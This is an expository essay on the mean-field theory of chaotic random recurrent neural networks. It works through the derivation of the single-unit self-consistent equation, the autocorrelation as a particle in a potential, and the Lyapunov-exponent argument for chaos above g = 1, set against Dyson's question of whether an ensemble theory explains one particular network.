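# Mean-Field Theory of Chaotic Random Networks and the Explanation of a Single Network

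## A network with random weights, and what a theory of it could explain

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units that feed their outputs back into one another, so its activity at one moment drives its activity at the next. Neuroscientists use such networks as simplified models of brain tissue, and engineers train them to perform tasks. In 1988 the physicists Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied large, untrained networks with random connection strengths. They found that the activity either dies out or keeps fluctuating without ever repeating itself, depending on one number that sets the overall strength of the connections. Their method, dynamic mean-field theory, also gives the statistics of the fluctuations. It uses only the probability distribution from which the connections are drawn, not the connections of any actual network, and its results hold for almost every network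 the distribution could produce. Whether such a result explains what one particular network does depends partly on the physics and partly on what counts as an explanation.

### The model

The network has N units. Each unit i has a state x_i, a number that changes over time according to

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j)

In the biological reading, x_i is the total input current to a neuron and tanh(x_i) is its output. The function tanh is S-shaped, passing through 0 and flattening out at −1 and 1. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (Kadmon and Sompolinsky, 2015) takes an output of 0 to mean a reference level of activity, 1 to mean firing at the maximum rate, and −1 to mean no firing. J_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. A positive weight excites the receiving unit, a negative weight inhibits it, and the size of the weight sets the strength of the effect.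 No unit connects to itself.

The term −x_i pulls each unit's state towards zero, and the sum is the input from the rest of the network. Without that input, the state would decay to about 37 per cent of its value in each unit of time. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, trace this class of model back to work by Amari in 1972.

The network's weights are random. Each weight J_ij is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance g²/N, where g is the coupling strength. Because the mean is 0, a weight is equally likely to be excitatory or inhibitory. Dividing by N keeps the total input to a unit about the same size as the network grows. With N = 1,000 and g = 1.5, for example, a typical weight is about 0.05 in size, and a unit adds up 999 contributions with mixed signs that largely cancel, leaving a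 total of order 1. If the weights stayed the same size as the network grew, a network a hundred times larger would deliver ten times the input to each unit and overwhelm the decay term.

Crisanti and Sompolinsky write the same model with g inside the tanh and with weights of variance 1/N. Multiplying every state by g turns their version into the one above. They also point out that drawing the weights from a bell curve is mostly a convenience. In the large-N limit, where the number of units goes to infinity, only the mean and variance of the weights matter, provided that the higher moments do not grow too fast with N.

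The N states at one moment form a point in N-dimensional space, and the path of that point over time is the network's trajectory. Once the weights are drawn, nothing in the equation is random, so the same starting point always gives the same trajectory. A fixed point is a state in which every rate of change is zero, so a network that reaches it stays there. The state with every x_i at zero is always a fixed point because tanh(0) = 0, but the weights determine whether the network returns to it after a small push.

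In chaos, another kind of long-run behaviour, the trajectory stays within bounds but never settles or repeats, and small differences between two starting points grow exponentially. If two copies of a chaotic network start with a difference in the eighth decimal place, their activity soon becomes unrelated, so long-range forecasts fail even though the equation is deterministic.

Crisanti and Sompolinsky note that if J_ij always equalled J_ji, the dynamics would descend an energy function and settle at a fixed point. Drawing the weights independently makes them asymmetric, so one unit's influence on another is unrelated to the influence in return. No such energy function then exists, and limit cycles (trajectories that repeat forever) and chaos become possible. Large networks of this type change sharply from silence to chaos as g passes 1.

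### One draw and all the draws

A network of 1,000 units has 999,000 weights. The ensemble is the set of all networks that the Gaussian recipe could produce, together with their probabilities. Two numbers, N and g, describe it completely. A realization, or draw, is a single network taken from the ensemble, with its weights then held fixed.

Physicists call this kind of randomness quenched disorder. It is set once, when the network is created, and stays fixed while the network runs. It is easy to confuse with noise, which changes from moment to moment. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (October 2026), which still treats the model as standard, combines fluctuating noise with fixed couplings drawn from a Gaussian ensemble once per realization.

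The only randomness in the 1988 model is quenched, yet the activity looks noisy. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (Kadmon, 2024) describes this as frozen noise in the wiring leading to dynamic noise in the activity, and counts the link between disorder and chaos among the main discoveries of the original work.

### Why anyone would pick the weights at random

Random networks were studied partly because of a puzzle about the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, though nobody believes that the brain's connections are just random Gaussian numbers. As Kadmon recounts it, a neuron taken out of the tissue and given a constant current responds regularly, and simple models predict its response well. The same neuron inside a working network fires irregularly, and its response varies when an experimenter repeats an identical stimulus. Kadmon and Sompolinsky add that the intervals between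 spikes look nearly like those of a Poisson process, in which events occur at random, regardless of when the last one occurred, and that recordings from inside cells suggest fluctuating input is the source. So the irregularity seems to come from the network. A model in which regular, deterministic parts produce irregular activity merely by being connected shows that this is at least possible.

The wiring was also unknown. Hertz, Lerchner and Ahmadi, in *Mean Field Methods for Cortical Network Dynamics*, put the number of inputs to a typical cortical neuron at around 10,000. Perhaps half come from neurons within half a millimetre, and at that scale the connections look highly random, with roughly a one in ten chance that any given pair is connected. Nemenman and Mehta (2025), in *Randomness with constraints*, a survey of random models across biology, write that early theorists lacked the data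 to pin down all the parameters, so they asked what could happen in a large system rather than what does happen in a particular instance. Better data have not made this statistical approach obsolete. Ocker, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *From the statistics of connectivity to the statistics of spike times*, wrote after remarkable new measurements of connectivity had become available, but they still sought to reduce the wiring diagram to the few features that drive network-wide activity.

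The remaining motive was that the mathematics already existed. Spin glasses are magnetic materials in which the couplings between atomic magnets, or spins, are disordered and fixed. Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, describe how Sompolinsky and Zippelius had reduced the dynamics of a spin glass to the equation of a single spin in a fluctuating field, and how the 1988 paper applied that technique to neurons. The technique works because the weights are random. A network with specific, intricate wiring would have been harder to solve, which is a small reason not to read the choice of model as a discovery about brains.

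One can test which features of the ensemble matter by changing them and redoing the calculation. In the cortex, a given neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, and no neuron fires at a negative rate. The 1988 model ignores both facts. Kadmon and Sompolinsky included both in a model with sparse connections and separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, and found the same kind of onset of chaos. However, they also found that if a unit's output rises sharply enough near its firing threshold, the transition disappears in the limit of a large network, and the fluctuations are chaotic even at small coupling strength.

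### Dyson's ensemble of systems

The idea of studying a complicated object through a population of random stand-ins comes from nuclear physics, where Eugene Wigner introduced it in the 1950s. Nemenman and Mehta present the random neural networks of 1988 as a descendant of this idea. Dyson (1962), in *Statistical Theory of the Energy Levels of Complex Systems. I*, gave the clearest account of what sort of theory it is.

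An atomic nucleus can have only certain energies, called levels. Theories of nuclear structure had explained the lowest levels of complex nuclei well. But experiments in which heavy nuclei capture neutrons revealed runs of about a hundred neighbouring levels around the millionth, and Dyson thought it improbable that anyone would ever explain each of them. He proposed a theory that would describe how irregular the sequence of levels should look in any nucleus too complicated to understand in detail, without predicting the sequence in any one nucleus.

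In ordinary statistical mechanics, a physicist studying a gas in a box knows the laws by which the molecules move and collide but not where each molecule is. The physicist therefore treats all possible states as equally probable and averages over them. This does not help with the energy levels of a nucleus, because they follow from the laws of interaction, whatever state the nucleus is in. Dyson therefore called for a new kind of statistical mechanics that gives up exact knowledge of the system itself rather than of its state. It treats the nucleus as a black box in which particles interact by unknown laws, and it averages over an ensemble of systems in which all possible laws are equally probable.

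"Equally probable" needs a definition when applied to laws, and Dyson gives one. He represents each system by a matrix that turns what goes into the box into what comes out. If someone adds a known interaction at the entrance and the matching one at the exit, a person who has no idea what the box contains is as ignorant as before, so the ensemble should stay the same. Dyson proved that only one ensemble meets this condition for the class of matrices that suits most nuclei.

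An ensemble can be a good guide to some quantities and useless for others. Dyson called his ensemble and Wigner's "gross mutilations of an actual nucleus", since a nucleus has infinitely many levels and the matrices have finitely many. The overall spread of levels in Wigner's ensemble is nothing like that of a nucleus. Dyson's hypothesis concerned only short runs of consecutive levels.

Dyson also raised a worry that bears on every later theory of this type. We have good reason to expect the average over states to describe the one gas we observe, because the gas could be in an enormous variety of states and very few of them are far from the average. But uranium-239 is a single, unique object, and Dyson wrote that the presumption that it is a good sample of the ensemble "cannot be compelling". It would not be a disaster if uranium-239 turned out to be a poor sample, because a departure from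 the average would be evidence of some order inside the nucleus that the ensemble leaves out.

Later physicists had a partial answer. *Random Matrices and Chaos in Nuclear Spectra* acknowledges that the theory predicts only ensemble averages, while an experiment always deals with a single system. It connects the two through ergodicity, which means that for almost every member of the ensemble, the average along its own spectrum equals the ensemble average. *Random Matrix Theories in Quantum Physics* adds that this requires a very large number of levels, ideally infinitely many. Random networks have a similar property called self-averaging, which means that certain quantities are nearly the same in every large draw. Ergodicity does not fully justify applying the theory to a real nucleus such as uranium-239, because the result concerns members of the ensemble and the nucleus was not drawn from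 it.

### Three networks

The running example is three imaginary networks, A, B and C. A and B are two random draws with N = 1,000 and g = 1.5, a strength at which such networks are usually chaotic. Their weights match only by chance, so the connection from unit 3 to unit 17 may excite in A and inhibit in B. C began as a third draw with the same N and g, but training on a task then adjusted its weights step by step until its output was correct.

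Dyson's worry about uranium hardly applies to A and B. A random number generator drew their weights from the distribution that the theory assumes, so they belong to the ensemble by construction, and the only risk is an unlucky draw. A theory that ignores the weights also discards information that its user already has, whereas Dyson gave up knowledge of the nucleus because he could not have it. All 999,000 weights of A are stored in a computer's memory, and anyone can run the equation forward and watch what A does.

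The theory cannot explain why unit 17 of A peaked at time 40, because B has the same N and g and its unit 17 was doing something else. It does provide an answer to why A fluctuates at all instead of falling silent, which is that a network built this way, with g well above 1, almost always fluctuates. The same answer applies to B. One reader will see this as the theory's great merit, because it shows that the particular weights made no difference. Another will object that an explanation made without examining A shows only that A's behaviour is unsurprising, and leaves out what in A produces it. A simulation of A has the opposite defect, because it uses every weight and reproduces every fluctuation without showing which of the weights mattered, or whether any did.

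C is a harder case. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes a line of studies in which learning turned the activity of random networks into stable trajectories, task-dependent regimes or attractor states, to which a network returns after a disturbance. C may well no longer be chaotic, although it has as many units as A and started from the same recipe. A single draw from the Gaussian distribution could have produced C's final weights, since the distribution rules out no set of weights. But a result about almost every network allows exceptions, and training can produce one of them. In this respect C is closer to uranium-239 than to A. Nobody drew it in its present form, and the order that the ensemble leaves out may be what lets it do its task. What, then, does a theory that is true of almost every draw explain about A, and what does it explain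 about C?

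## How thousands of coupled units reduce to one unit driven by noise

How the weights drop out of the theory determines what it can explain about network A or network C. Dynamic mean-field theory replaces N coupled equations with one equation for a single unit that receives a random input. The 1988 paper, published in a journal with tight page limits, stated this result but skipped most of the derivation. Helias and Dahmen remark that much later work started from the result without revisiting its origins. Crisanti and Sompolinsky published the full calculation thirty years after that paper, expanding a manuscript they had written in 1988.

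Each unit adds up inputs from all the others. Because these inputs are many, small and nearly unrelated, their total behaves like random noise with a bell-curve distribution, which is completely described by how its values at different times are correlated. That correlation depends on an average over the whole population and does not depend on which units connect to which. Since all units are statistically alike, one unit can stand in for the population. The noise driving this unit must then have exactly the correlations that the unit's own output implies.

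### The input to one unit

Write φ for the function tanh. The input that unit i receives from the rest of the network is

η_i(t) = Σ_j J_ij φ(x_j(t))

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly related terms approximately follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Here the sum varies over time, so it is approximately a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of times are jointly Gaussian. If its mean is zero, its autocorrelation function determines all its other statistics.

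Samuelides and Cessac, in *Random Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics*, reach the Gaussian process by holding the trajectories of all the units fixed and letting only the weights vary. The input is then exactly Gaussian for a network of any size, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is Gaussian. Its autocorrelation is easy to work out. The product η_i(s)η_i(t) contains a term for every pair of weights J_ij and J_ik. Two different weights are independent with mean zero, so their product averages to zero, and only the squares survive, each with average g²/N. This leaves

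(g²/N) Σ_j φ(x_j(s)) φ(x_j(t))

The index i has disappeared, so every unit receives noise with the same statistics. Inputs to different units are also independent because they use different weights.

No one can vary the weights of A and hold its trajectories fixed, because changing the weights also changes the activity. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, avoids this problem with the cavity method, which adds one new unit to a network that is already running. The new unit's incoming weights are drawn independently of the activity already under way, so the Gaussian argument applies to its input.

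But the new unit also disturbs the others, and this disturbance feeds back to it. Each existing unit shifts by an amount of order 1/√N, and the new unit receives these shifts through its incoming weights. Because its incoming and outgoing weights are independent, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The total feedback is therefore also of order 1/√N and vanishes as the network grows. The new unit is no different from any other, so the same description holds for all of them.

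This step relies on the weights being independent. *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks* (Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar, 2022) treats the case where J_ij and J_ji are partly correlated. The echo then no longer cancels, and the equation for the single unit gains a term that feeds its own past output back into it. Samuelides and Cessac call independence crucial, and wrote that no mean-field method they knew could handle correlated weights, such as those that learning produces. The partly correlated case shows that mean-field theory can handle some correlations, but this derivation covers A and B and not the trained network C.

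### Averaging over all possible weights

The cavity argument is quick, but Crisanti and Sompolinsky warn that intuitive constructions like it make it hard to tell which solutions are stable or to compute corrections for a finite network. They instead average over the weights explicitly, using a generating functional.

The generating function of a single random number x is Z(j) = ⟨e^(jx)⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over x. Its nth derivative at j = 0 is the mean of xⁿ, so the first derivative gives the mean of x and the second gives the mean of x². If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², then Z(j) = e^(σ²j²/2).

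A trajectory is a random function rather than a random number. Schücker, Goedeke and colleagues (2016), in *Functional methods for disordered neural networks*, cut time into short slices and give the value of x in each slice its own j. As the slices shrink, the list of j's turns into a function j(t), and the generating function turns into

Z[j] = ⟨exp ∫ j(t) x(t) dt⟩

A functional takes a whole function as its input. Differentiating Z with respect to j at times t and s gives the autocorrelation ⟨x(t)x(s)⟩.

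For a network with given weights, the equation of motion enters as a constraint. Out of all conceivable paths, only those that obey the equation count. A Dirac delta, a spike that is zero unless its argument is zero, enforces this for every unit in every time slice. One then writes each delta as an integral over an auxiliary variable, x̃_i(t). The result, with J standing for the full set of weights, is

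Z[j](J) = ∫Dx ∫Dx̃ exp{ Σ_i ∫ x̃_i [dx_i/dt + x_i − Σ_k J_ik φ(x_k)] dt + Σ_i ∫ j_i x_i dt }

where the symbols ∫Dx and ∫Dx̃ stand for sums over all possible paths.

This expression has two useful properties. First, each weight appears only once, multiplied by a quantity that contains no weights. Second, when every j is zero, Z equals 1 whatever the weights are, because probabilities add up to 1. Z therefore needs no normalizing factor that differs from network to network, so averaging Z over the weights gives the averaged correlation functions directly.

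The average itself is a short calculation. Let y_ik = ∫ x̃_i(t) φ(x_k(t)) dt. The weight J_ik then contributes the factor exp(−J_ik y_ik), and by the Gaussian formula above its average is exp(g² y_ik² / 2N). Multiplying the factors for all pairs of units adds up their exponents, and the sum can be rearranged into

½ ∫∫ [Σ_i x̃_i(t) x̃_i(s)] Q(t,s) dt ds, with Q(t,s) = (g²/N) Σ_k φ(x_k(t)) φ(x_k(s))

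The rearrangement adds terms in which a unit connects to itself, but these contribute only a correction of order 1/N. The formula now contains g and the population quantity Q in place of the individual weights. This is the same expression that resulted from holding the trajectories fixed.

The calculation also shows why the weights need not be Gaussian. If each weight were +g/√N or −g/√N with equal probability, the exponent would gain further terms, the largest proportional to y_ik⁴/N². There are about N² pairs, so these terms sum to order 1. The variance terms sum to order N and therefore dominate in a large network.

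### Replacing the population quantity by its mean

After the averaging, the units interact only through Q, so each one responds to the population as a whole rather than to particular neighbours. The remaining step is to deal with Q, which depends on the activity of all the units.

Helias and Dahmen treat Q as a variable in its own right. They enforce its definition with another delta, which brings in a second auxiliary variable, here Q̂. For given values of Q and Q̂, the units no longer refer to one another, and the sum over paths splits into N identical factors. A product of N identical factors is one factor raised to the power N, so the whole expression takes the form

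∫ exp(N · f(Q, Q̂)) dQ dQ̂

where f does not depend on N.

Integrals like this become simple when N is large. In a toy version with one real variable Q, a value of Q where f is 0.01 below its peak contributes e^(−10), or about 1/22,000, as much as the peak when N = 1,000, and e^(−100) as much when N = 10,000. Nearly all of the integral comes from values of Q near the peak, so one can evaluate the integrand there and ignore the rest. Physicists call this the saddle-point approximation.

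Setting the derivatives of f to zero gives the dominant values:

Q*(t,s) = g² ⟨φ(x(t)) φ(x(s))⟩ and Q̂* = 0

The first condition replaces the sum over all units with an average over the possible histories of one unit. The second keeps the theory consistent, because a nonzero Q̂ would violate Z = 1 and allow responses to precede their causes.

The approximation becomes exact in the large-N limit, although the proof of this is a little weaker than physicists' usage suggests. Samuelides and Cessac point out that rigorous proofs of convergence for large networks cover only finite time intervals, whereas the steady state concerns behaviour over unlimited time.

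### A unit that has to generate its own noise

With Q fixed at its dominant value, the exponent for each unit contains the term ½ ∫∫ x̃(t) Q*(t,s) x̃(s) dt ds. Gaussian noise with autocorrelation Q* contributes exactly this term. The network has therefore become a collection of separate units, each obeying

dx/dt = −x + η(t), with ⟨η(t)η(s)⟩ = g² ⟨φ(x(t)) φ(x(s))⟩

The noise stands for the output of the rest of the population, which consists of units just like this one. The right-hand side of the second equation therefore contains the unit's response, so the noise can't be specified before the response is known, as it would be in an ordinary problem of this type. The equations have to be solved together, and the requirement that they agree is the self-consistency condition.

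An iterative procedure can find noise that meets the condition. It starts with a guess for the noise's autocorrelation, generates many samples of noise with that autocorrelation, and runs the unit on each. The autocorrelation of the unit's output, measured across these runs and multiplied by g², becomes the next guess. If the guesses converge, the noise's autocorrelation equals g² times that of the output, as the condition requires.

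For weak coupling, with g below 1, the only solution to the condition is a silent network. The term −x smooths the input, so the variance of x cannot exceed the variance of the noise η. The variance of η is g² times the average of tanh²(x), which cannot exceed g² times the variance of x, because tanh(x) is never larger in magnitude than x. The variance of x is therefore at most g² times itself, which is possible for g below 1 only if the variance is zero. When g is above 1, this argument no longer rules out activity.

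The noise η has the same statistics as a unit's real input, but the real input in A is a definite sum over the other 999 units. In *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon (2026) found that the exact shape of the output function determines whether the effective noise keeps adding uncertainty that observing a single unit cannot remove. It does with tanh, but with the error function, a very similar S-shaped curve, the complete past of one unit determines its entire future in the large-N limit, so predicting that future requires neither the weights nor the activity of the other units. They write that researchers usually treat the noise as a continual source of new uncertainty.

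Averaging over the weights produces an equation that looks random, but for some networks the randomness lies only in which trajectory occurs, because the trajectory's complete past determines how it continues. The complete past means the exact continuous curve. With limited detail, the forecast horizon grows only as the logarithm of the number of features resolved.

### The autocorrelation as a moving particle

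The order parameter of the theory is the autocorrelation function c(τ) = ⟨x(t)x(t+τ)⟩. Its value at zero delay, c₀ = c(0), is the variance of the unit's state. To get an equation for it, write the one-unit equation at time t and again at time s, multiply the two and average:

(d/dt + 1)(d/ds + 1) ⟨x(t)x(s)⟩ = g² ⟨φ(x(t)) φ(x(s))⟩

In the steady state only the delay τ = t − s matters. The derivative with respect to t then acts as d/dτ and the one with respect to s as −d/dτ, so the two brackets multiply out to 1 − d²/dτ². This gives

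d²c/dτ² = c − g² ⟨φ(x(t)) φ(x(t+τ))⟩

The state x is a smoothed version of Gaussian noise, and smoothing keeps a process Gaussian. The pair x(t) and x(t+τ) therefore follows a two-variable Gaussian distribution with variance c₀ and covariance c(τ). These two numbers determine the average of φ(x(t))φ(x(t+τ)) on the right, which we can evaluate as an integral, so the average adds no new unknown. This reduces a problem about random functions to an ordinary differential equation for c(τ).

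The equation has the same form as Newton's law for a particle, with c as the position, τ as the time and a force that comes from a potential V:

d²c/dτ² = −∂V/∂c, with V(c; c₀) = −c²/2 + g² [⟨Φ(x₁)Φ(x₂)⟩ − ⟨Φ(x)⟩²]

Here Φ(x) = ln cosh(x) is the integral of tanh, x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian with variance c₀ and covariance c, and x is Gaussian with variance c₀. By Price's theorem, differentiating the product average with respect to c replaces each Φ with its derivative φ. The subtracted term only sets the potential to zero at c = 0.

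We can now picture c(τ) as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. The ball starts at c₀ with zero velocity, because the autocorrelation is smooth and the same for positive and negative delays. It can never move farther from zero than c₀, because an autocorrelation is largest in magnitude at zero delay. Unusually, the landscape's shape also depends on c₀, so changing the starting point changes the landscape. Self-consistency requires the ball to start at the same c₀ that shaped the landscape.

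### The solution at g = 2

In the potential, the term −c²/2 curves downwards and the term with g² curves upwards. When the activity is weak, tanh is almost a straight line and the second term is about g²c²/2. At g = 2 this is four times the size of the first term, so the potential has its minimum at c = 0. When the activity is stronger, the units spend much of their time on the flat parts of tanh, which weakens the upward term. If c₀ is large enough, the potential has a local maximum at c = 0, with a minimum on each side.

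Helias and Dahmen plot the potential at g = 2 for c₀ = 1.6, 1.8, 1.924, 2 and 2.2. At 1.924, the ball starts at the same height as the hilltop at c = 0. It rolls down through the dip and up the other side with just enough energy to reach the top, which it approaches ever more slowly. The ball's position represents the autocorrelation c(τ), so c(τ) falls from 1.924 towards zero without rising again, and the unit's state gradually becomes uncorrelated with its earlier state.

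The number is easy to check. At the starting point, equal height means

c₀²/2 = g² × (variance of ln cosh x)

For a Gaussian x with variance 1.924, the variance of ln cosh x is about 0.463. Four times this is 1.85, which is also half of 1.924 squared. For networks A and B, where g = 1.5, the same condition gives a c₀ of about 0.75.

The g = 2 case also illustrates the self-consistency condition. If the unit's state x has variance 1.92, its output tanh(x) has variance of about 0.51. Multiplying by g² = 4 gives noise with variance 2.05. The unit smooths this noise, so its state has variance 1.92, the same value as at the start.

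To test the prediction, Helias and Dahmen simulated a network of 5,000 units at g = 2, without external noise, for 1,000 steps of 0.1 time units each. The network has nearly 25 million weights, but the theoretical curve is computed without using any of them or fitting any parameters, by solving for c₀ and then integrating the equation of motion. They report that the predicted autocorrelation agrees well with the simulation, both in this case and with external noise of various strengths. The theory does not predict the activity of any individual unit.

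For most values of g, c(τ) has to be found by numerical integration. Just above g = 1, however, Crisanti and Sompolinsky obtain the formula c(τ) ≈ (g − 1)/cosh((g − 1)τ/√3), so the fluctuations are weak and slow close to the transition.

### Why the correlations decay

The ball need not start at the height of the hilltop. Other starting points also satisfy the self-consistency condition, and each of them would describe a different kind of network activity. At g = 2 the possibilities, apart from silence, are these:

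| Starting value c₀ | Motion of the ball | Activity it would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.92 | Swings through zero to −c₀ and back | A cycle that repeats forever |
| 1.92 | Rolls to zero and stays there | Irregular activity that loses its memory |
| Between 1.92 and 2.12 | Swings back and forth without reaching zero | A cycle that repeats forever |
| 2.12 | Does not move | A fixed point with nonzero states |

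Above 2.12 the force at the start points outwards and there is no acceptable solution.

The saddle-point calculation does not select one of these. Crisanti and Sompolinsky showed that all of them pass the stability test from the single-network calculation, because averaging over the weights can hide an instability. If a small push sends one network one way and another network the opposite way, the average response is zero even though both networks have moved.

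They therefore studied two copies of the network with the same weights and examined how small changes in the correlation between the copies behave. These changes obey an equation with a set of characteristic values, and a solution is unstable if one of these values is exactly zero. For the fixed point and the cycles, the values form continuous bands, one of which includes zero. For the decaying solution, the relevant values are separated by gaps, and none is zero. The decaying solution is therefore the only stable one, and it describes the state the network reaches with probability approaching 1 as N grows.

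Helias and Dahmen add a more intuitive reason. If each unit also receives a little independent noise from outside, the noise gradually destroys any exact repetition, so the correlations have to decay. The decaying solution remains the correct choice without that noise. Here, "stable" describes the network's statistics. Two copies of the network that start almost alike still drift apart, at a rate given by the Lyapunov exponent, but c(τ) stays the same for both.

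### What the single unit retains

Because the process is Gaussian, c(τ) determines every statistic of a representative unit's activity, including the size of the fluctuations, the time over which they fade, and how often the unit's output is close to saturation. At g = 2, for instance, the output exceeds 0.9 in magnitude about 29 per cent of the time. These statistics are self-averaging, so they apply to A as well as to the ensemble.

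The one-unit equation no longer contains the weights or identifies individual units. Samuelides and Cessac note that the order parameters stay the same under any permutation of the units. Swapping the labels of units 3 and 17 in A, for example, would leave every population average unchanged. Because the equation has no unit index, it doesn't show which units have strong or weak connections to their neighbours, or which units tend to rise together.

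The reduction to one unit leaves out the relations between units. Clark and colleagues write that, to leading order, the network decouples into N processes that do not interact. In a network with one particular draw of the weights, two units have a weak correlation of order 1/√N, or about 0.03 in a network of 1,000, and its sign and size depend on those weights. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses averages over products of two activities, like c(τ), to characterize single units, and averages over products of four to describe collective activity.

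These correlations are weak individually but can matter together, because a network of 1,000 units has nearly half a million pairs. Clark and colleagues extended the cavity method by adding two units instead of one to calculate the typical strength of the correlations. They found patterns of activity across the population that change much more slowly than any individual unit does and that can't be inferred from c(τ) alone.

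### A short description of high-dimensional activity

Although one unit can stand in for thousands, the activity of the whole network may still be very complicated, and its path need not be confined to a few directions in its N-dimensional space. The function c(τ) is a short description of the statistics of that path, just as temperature is a single number describing a gas whose molecules move in an enormous number of independent ways.

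Clark and colleagues measured how complicated it is. Recording the state of the network at many moments gives a cloud of points in N-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which this cloud spreads, and the variance λ along each of them. The participation ratio then estimates how many directions matter:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the variance is spread equally over K directions and is zero in all others, the ratio is K. (They divide it by N to get a fraction of the maximum.)

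At a fixed g above 1, the number of directions over which the network's activity spreads grows in proportion to N. As a fraction of N, it rises with g but levels off at 6.02 per cent for the states x and 12.6 per cent for the outputs tanh(x). With very strong coupling, the states therefore spread over about 60 directions in a network of 1,000 units and about 6,000 in a network of 100,000, although c(τ) is the same for both.

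The participation ratio can overstate the dimension of a curved set because it counts the directions of a flat space that the activity roughly fills. A wire bent into a tangle, for example, extends in three directions although the wire itself is one-dimensional. The count also depends on which variables one uses, as the difference between 6.02 and 12.6 per cent shows. Clark avoided these problems by calculating the dimension of the attractor, which is the set of states that the trajectory keeps to after it has settled down. This dimension also grows in proportion to N, and it stays below about a tenth of N even at large g.

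By either measure, the activity uses only a small part of the space available to it, but both measures increase without limit as the network grows. A few coordinates would therefore not be enough to follow the path of a large random network, even though one function describes the fluctuations of every unit in it.

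## When the network becomes chaotic

Below g = 1, the only solution to the one-unit equation is silence. Above it, the stable solution has an autocorrelation c(τ) that decays to zero, but this decay alone does not prove that the activity is chaotic. A network with g = 0.9 that receives external noise also has a decaying autocorrelation, yet two copies of it that start in different states and receive the same noise converge to the same activity. Chaos depends on whether a small difference between two states of the same network grows, and c(τ) describes only one trajectory. Crisanti and Sompolinsky therefore treat the decay only as a hint of chaos and calculate the Lyapunov exponent separately.

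### Why silence gives way at g = 1

Near silence all the states are small and tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the equation of motion becomes linear:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j

The eigenvectors of the weight matrix J are patterns of activity that keep their shape under this equation. J multiplies each one by a number, its eigenvalue μ, so the pattern evolves as e^((μ−1)t). The eigenvalues of an asymmetric matrix are usually complex numbers. The imaginary part makes the pattern oscillate, and the real part determines whether it grows. Silence is stable if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, and unstable if even one has a real part above 1.

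The circular law, a result from random matrix theory, locates the eigenvalues of a large random matrix without using its individual entries. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance g²/N, then as N grows the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius g around zero in the complex plane. The disc reaches the line at 1 when g = 1. At g = 0.9 the slowest-decaying pattern shrinks as e^(−0.1t). At g = 1.5 about 11 per cent of the disc lies beyond the line, so roughly 110 of the 1,000 patterns grow in each of networks A and B, the fastest as e^(0.5t).

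Harish and Hansel (2015), in *Asynchronous Rate Chaos in Spiking Neuronal Circuits*, studied the disc numerically in a related model with sparse inhibitory connections. In a network of 10,000 units, the bulk of the eigenvalues filled a disc evenly, and the fixed point became unstable when the edge of the disc crossed 1. In any one finite matrix the edge is slightly ragged, so its threshold is close to 1 but not exactly 1.

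One can also change g in a single network. Multiplying every weight of A by 0.6 lowers g from 1.5 to 0.9 but preserves each connection's sign and relative strength. The disc shrinks by the same factor, and A almost certainly falls silent. Randomly shuffling A's original weights among its connections leaves g at 1.5 and almost certainly produces another active network.

The linear equation holds only while the states are small. The growth stops once the growing patterns push units onto the flat parts of tanh. The eigenvalues at silence don't show whether the network then settles into another steady state, repeats a cycle or becomes chaotic.

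### Two copies of one network

Take two copies of A, with identical weights and slightly different states. Write x for the state of a unit in the first copy and y for the state of the same unit in the second. Each copy has settled into its usual statistics, so each has the autocorrelation c(τ). The new quantity is the cross-correlation r(t,s) = ⟨x(t)y(s)⟩. At equal times it measures how far apart the copies are, because

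⟨(x − y)²⟩ = 2c₀ − 2r(t,t)

If the copies coincide, r(t,t) equals c₀. If they have become unrelated, it is zero.

Since the copies have the same weights, the noises that stand for their inputs are correlated. Repeating the derivation of the equation for c(τ), with one factor from each copy, gives

(∂/∂t + 1)(∂/∂s + 1) r(t,s) = g² ⟨φ(x(t)) φ(y(s))⟩

Identical copies satisfy this equation, with r(t,s) = c(t − s). For nearly identical copies, write r(t,s) = c(t − s) − ε(t,s), where ε is small. The squared distance between the copies is then 2ε(t,t), and to first order

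(∂/∂t + 1)(∂/∂s + 1) ε(t,s) = g² ⟨φ′(x(t)) φ′(x(s))⟩ ε(t,s)

Here φ′ is the slope of tanh. A unit on the steep part of tanh passes a difference on to the rest of the network, and a unit on the flat part nearly erases it.

Now look for a difference that grows at a steady rate, of the form ε = e^(λ(t+s)) ψ(t − s). At equal times the squared distance grows as e^(2λt), so the distance itself grows as e^(λt), and λ is a Lyapunov exponent. Substituting this form leaves an equation for ψ as a function of the delay τ:

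−d²ψ/dτ² + W(τ)ψ = Eψ

with W(τ) = 1 − g² ⟨φ′(x(t)) φ′(x(t+τ))⟩ and E = 1 − (1 + λ)²

This is the form of the Schrödinger equation for a quantum particle in a valley W, with the delay in place of the particle's position. The network has nothing quantum about it, but the mathematics carries over. Solutions confined to the valley exist only at certain values of E, the energy levels, and the lowest level E₀ gives the largest exponent:

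λ = −1 + √(1 − E₀)

If E₀ is negative, λ is positive and the network is chaotic.

We can find the sign of E₀ without solving the equation above. Differentiating the particle equation for the autocorrelation, d²c/dτ² = −∂V/∂c, with respect to τ gives that same equation with ψ = dc/dτ and E = 0, because W is minus the curvature of V at c(τ). Zero is therefore one of the levels. In equations of this type, the lowest solution never changes sign, the next one changes sign once, and so on. The autocorrelation is symmetric around its peak at τ = 0, so its derivative is positive before the peak and negative after it. Since the derivative changes sign once, exactly one level, E₀, lies below zero, and the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive.

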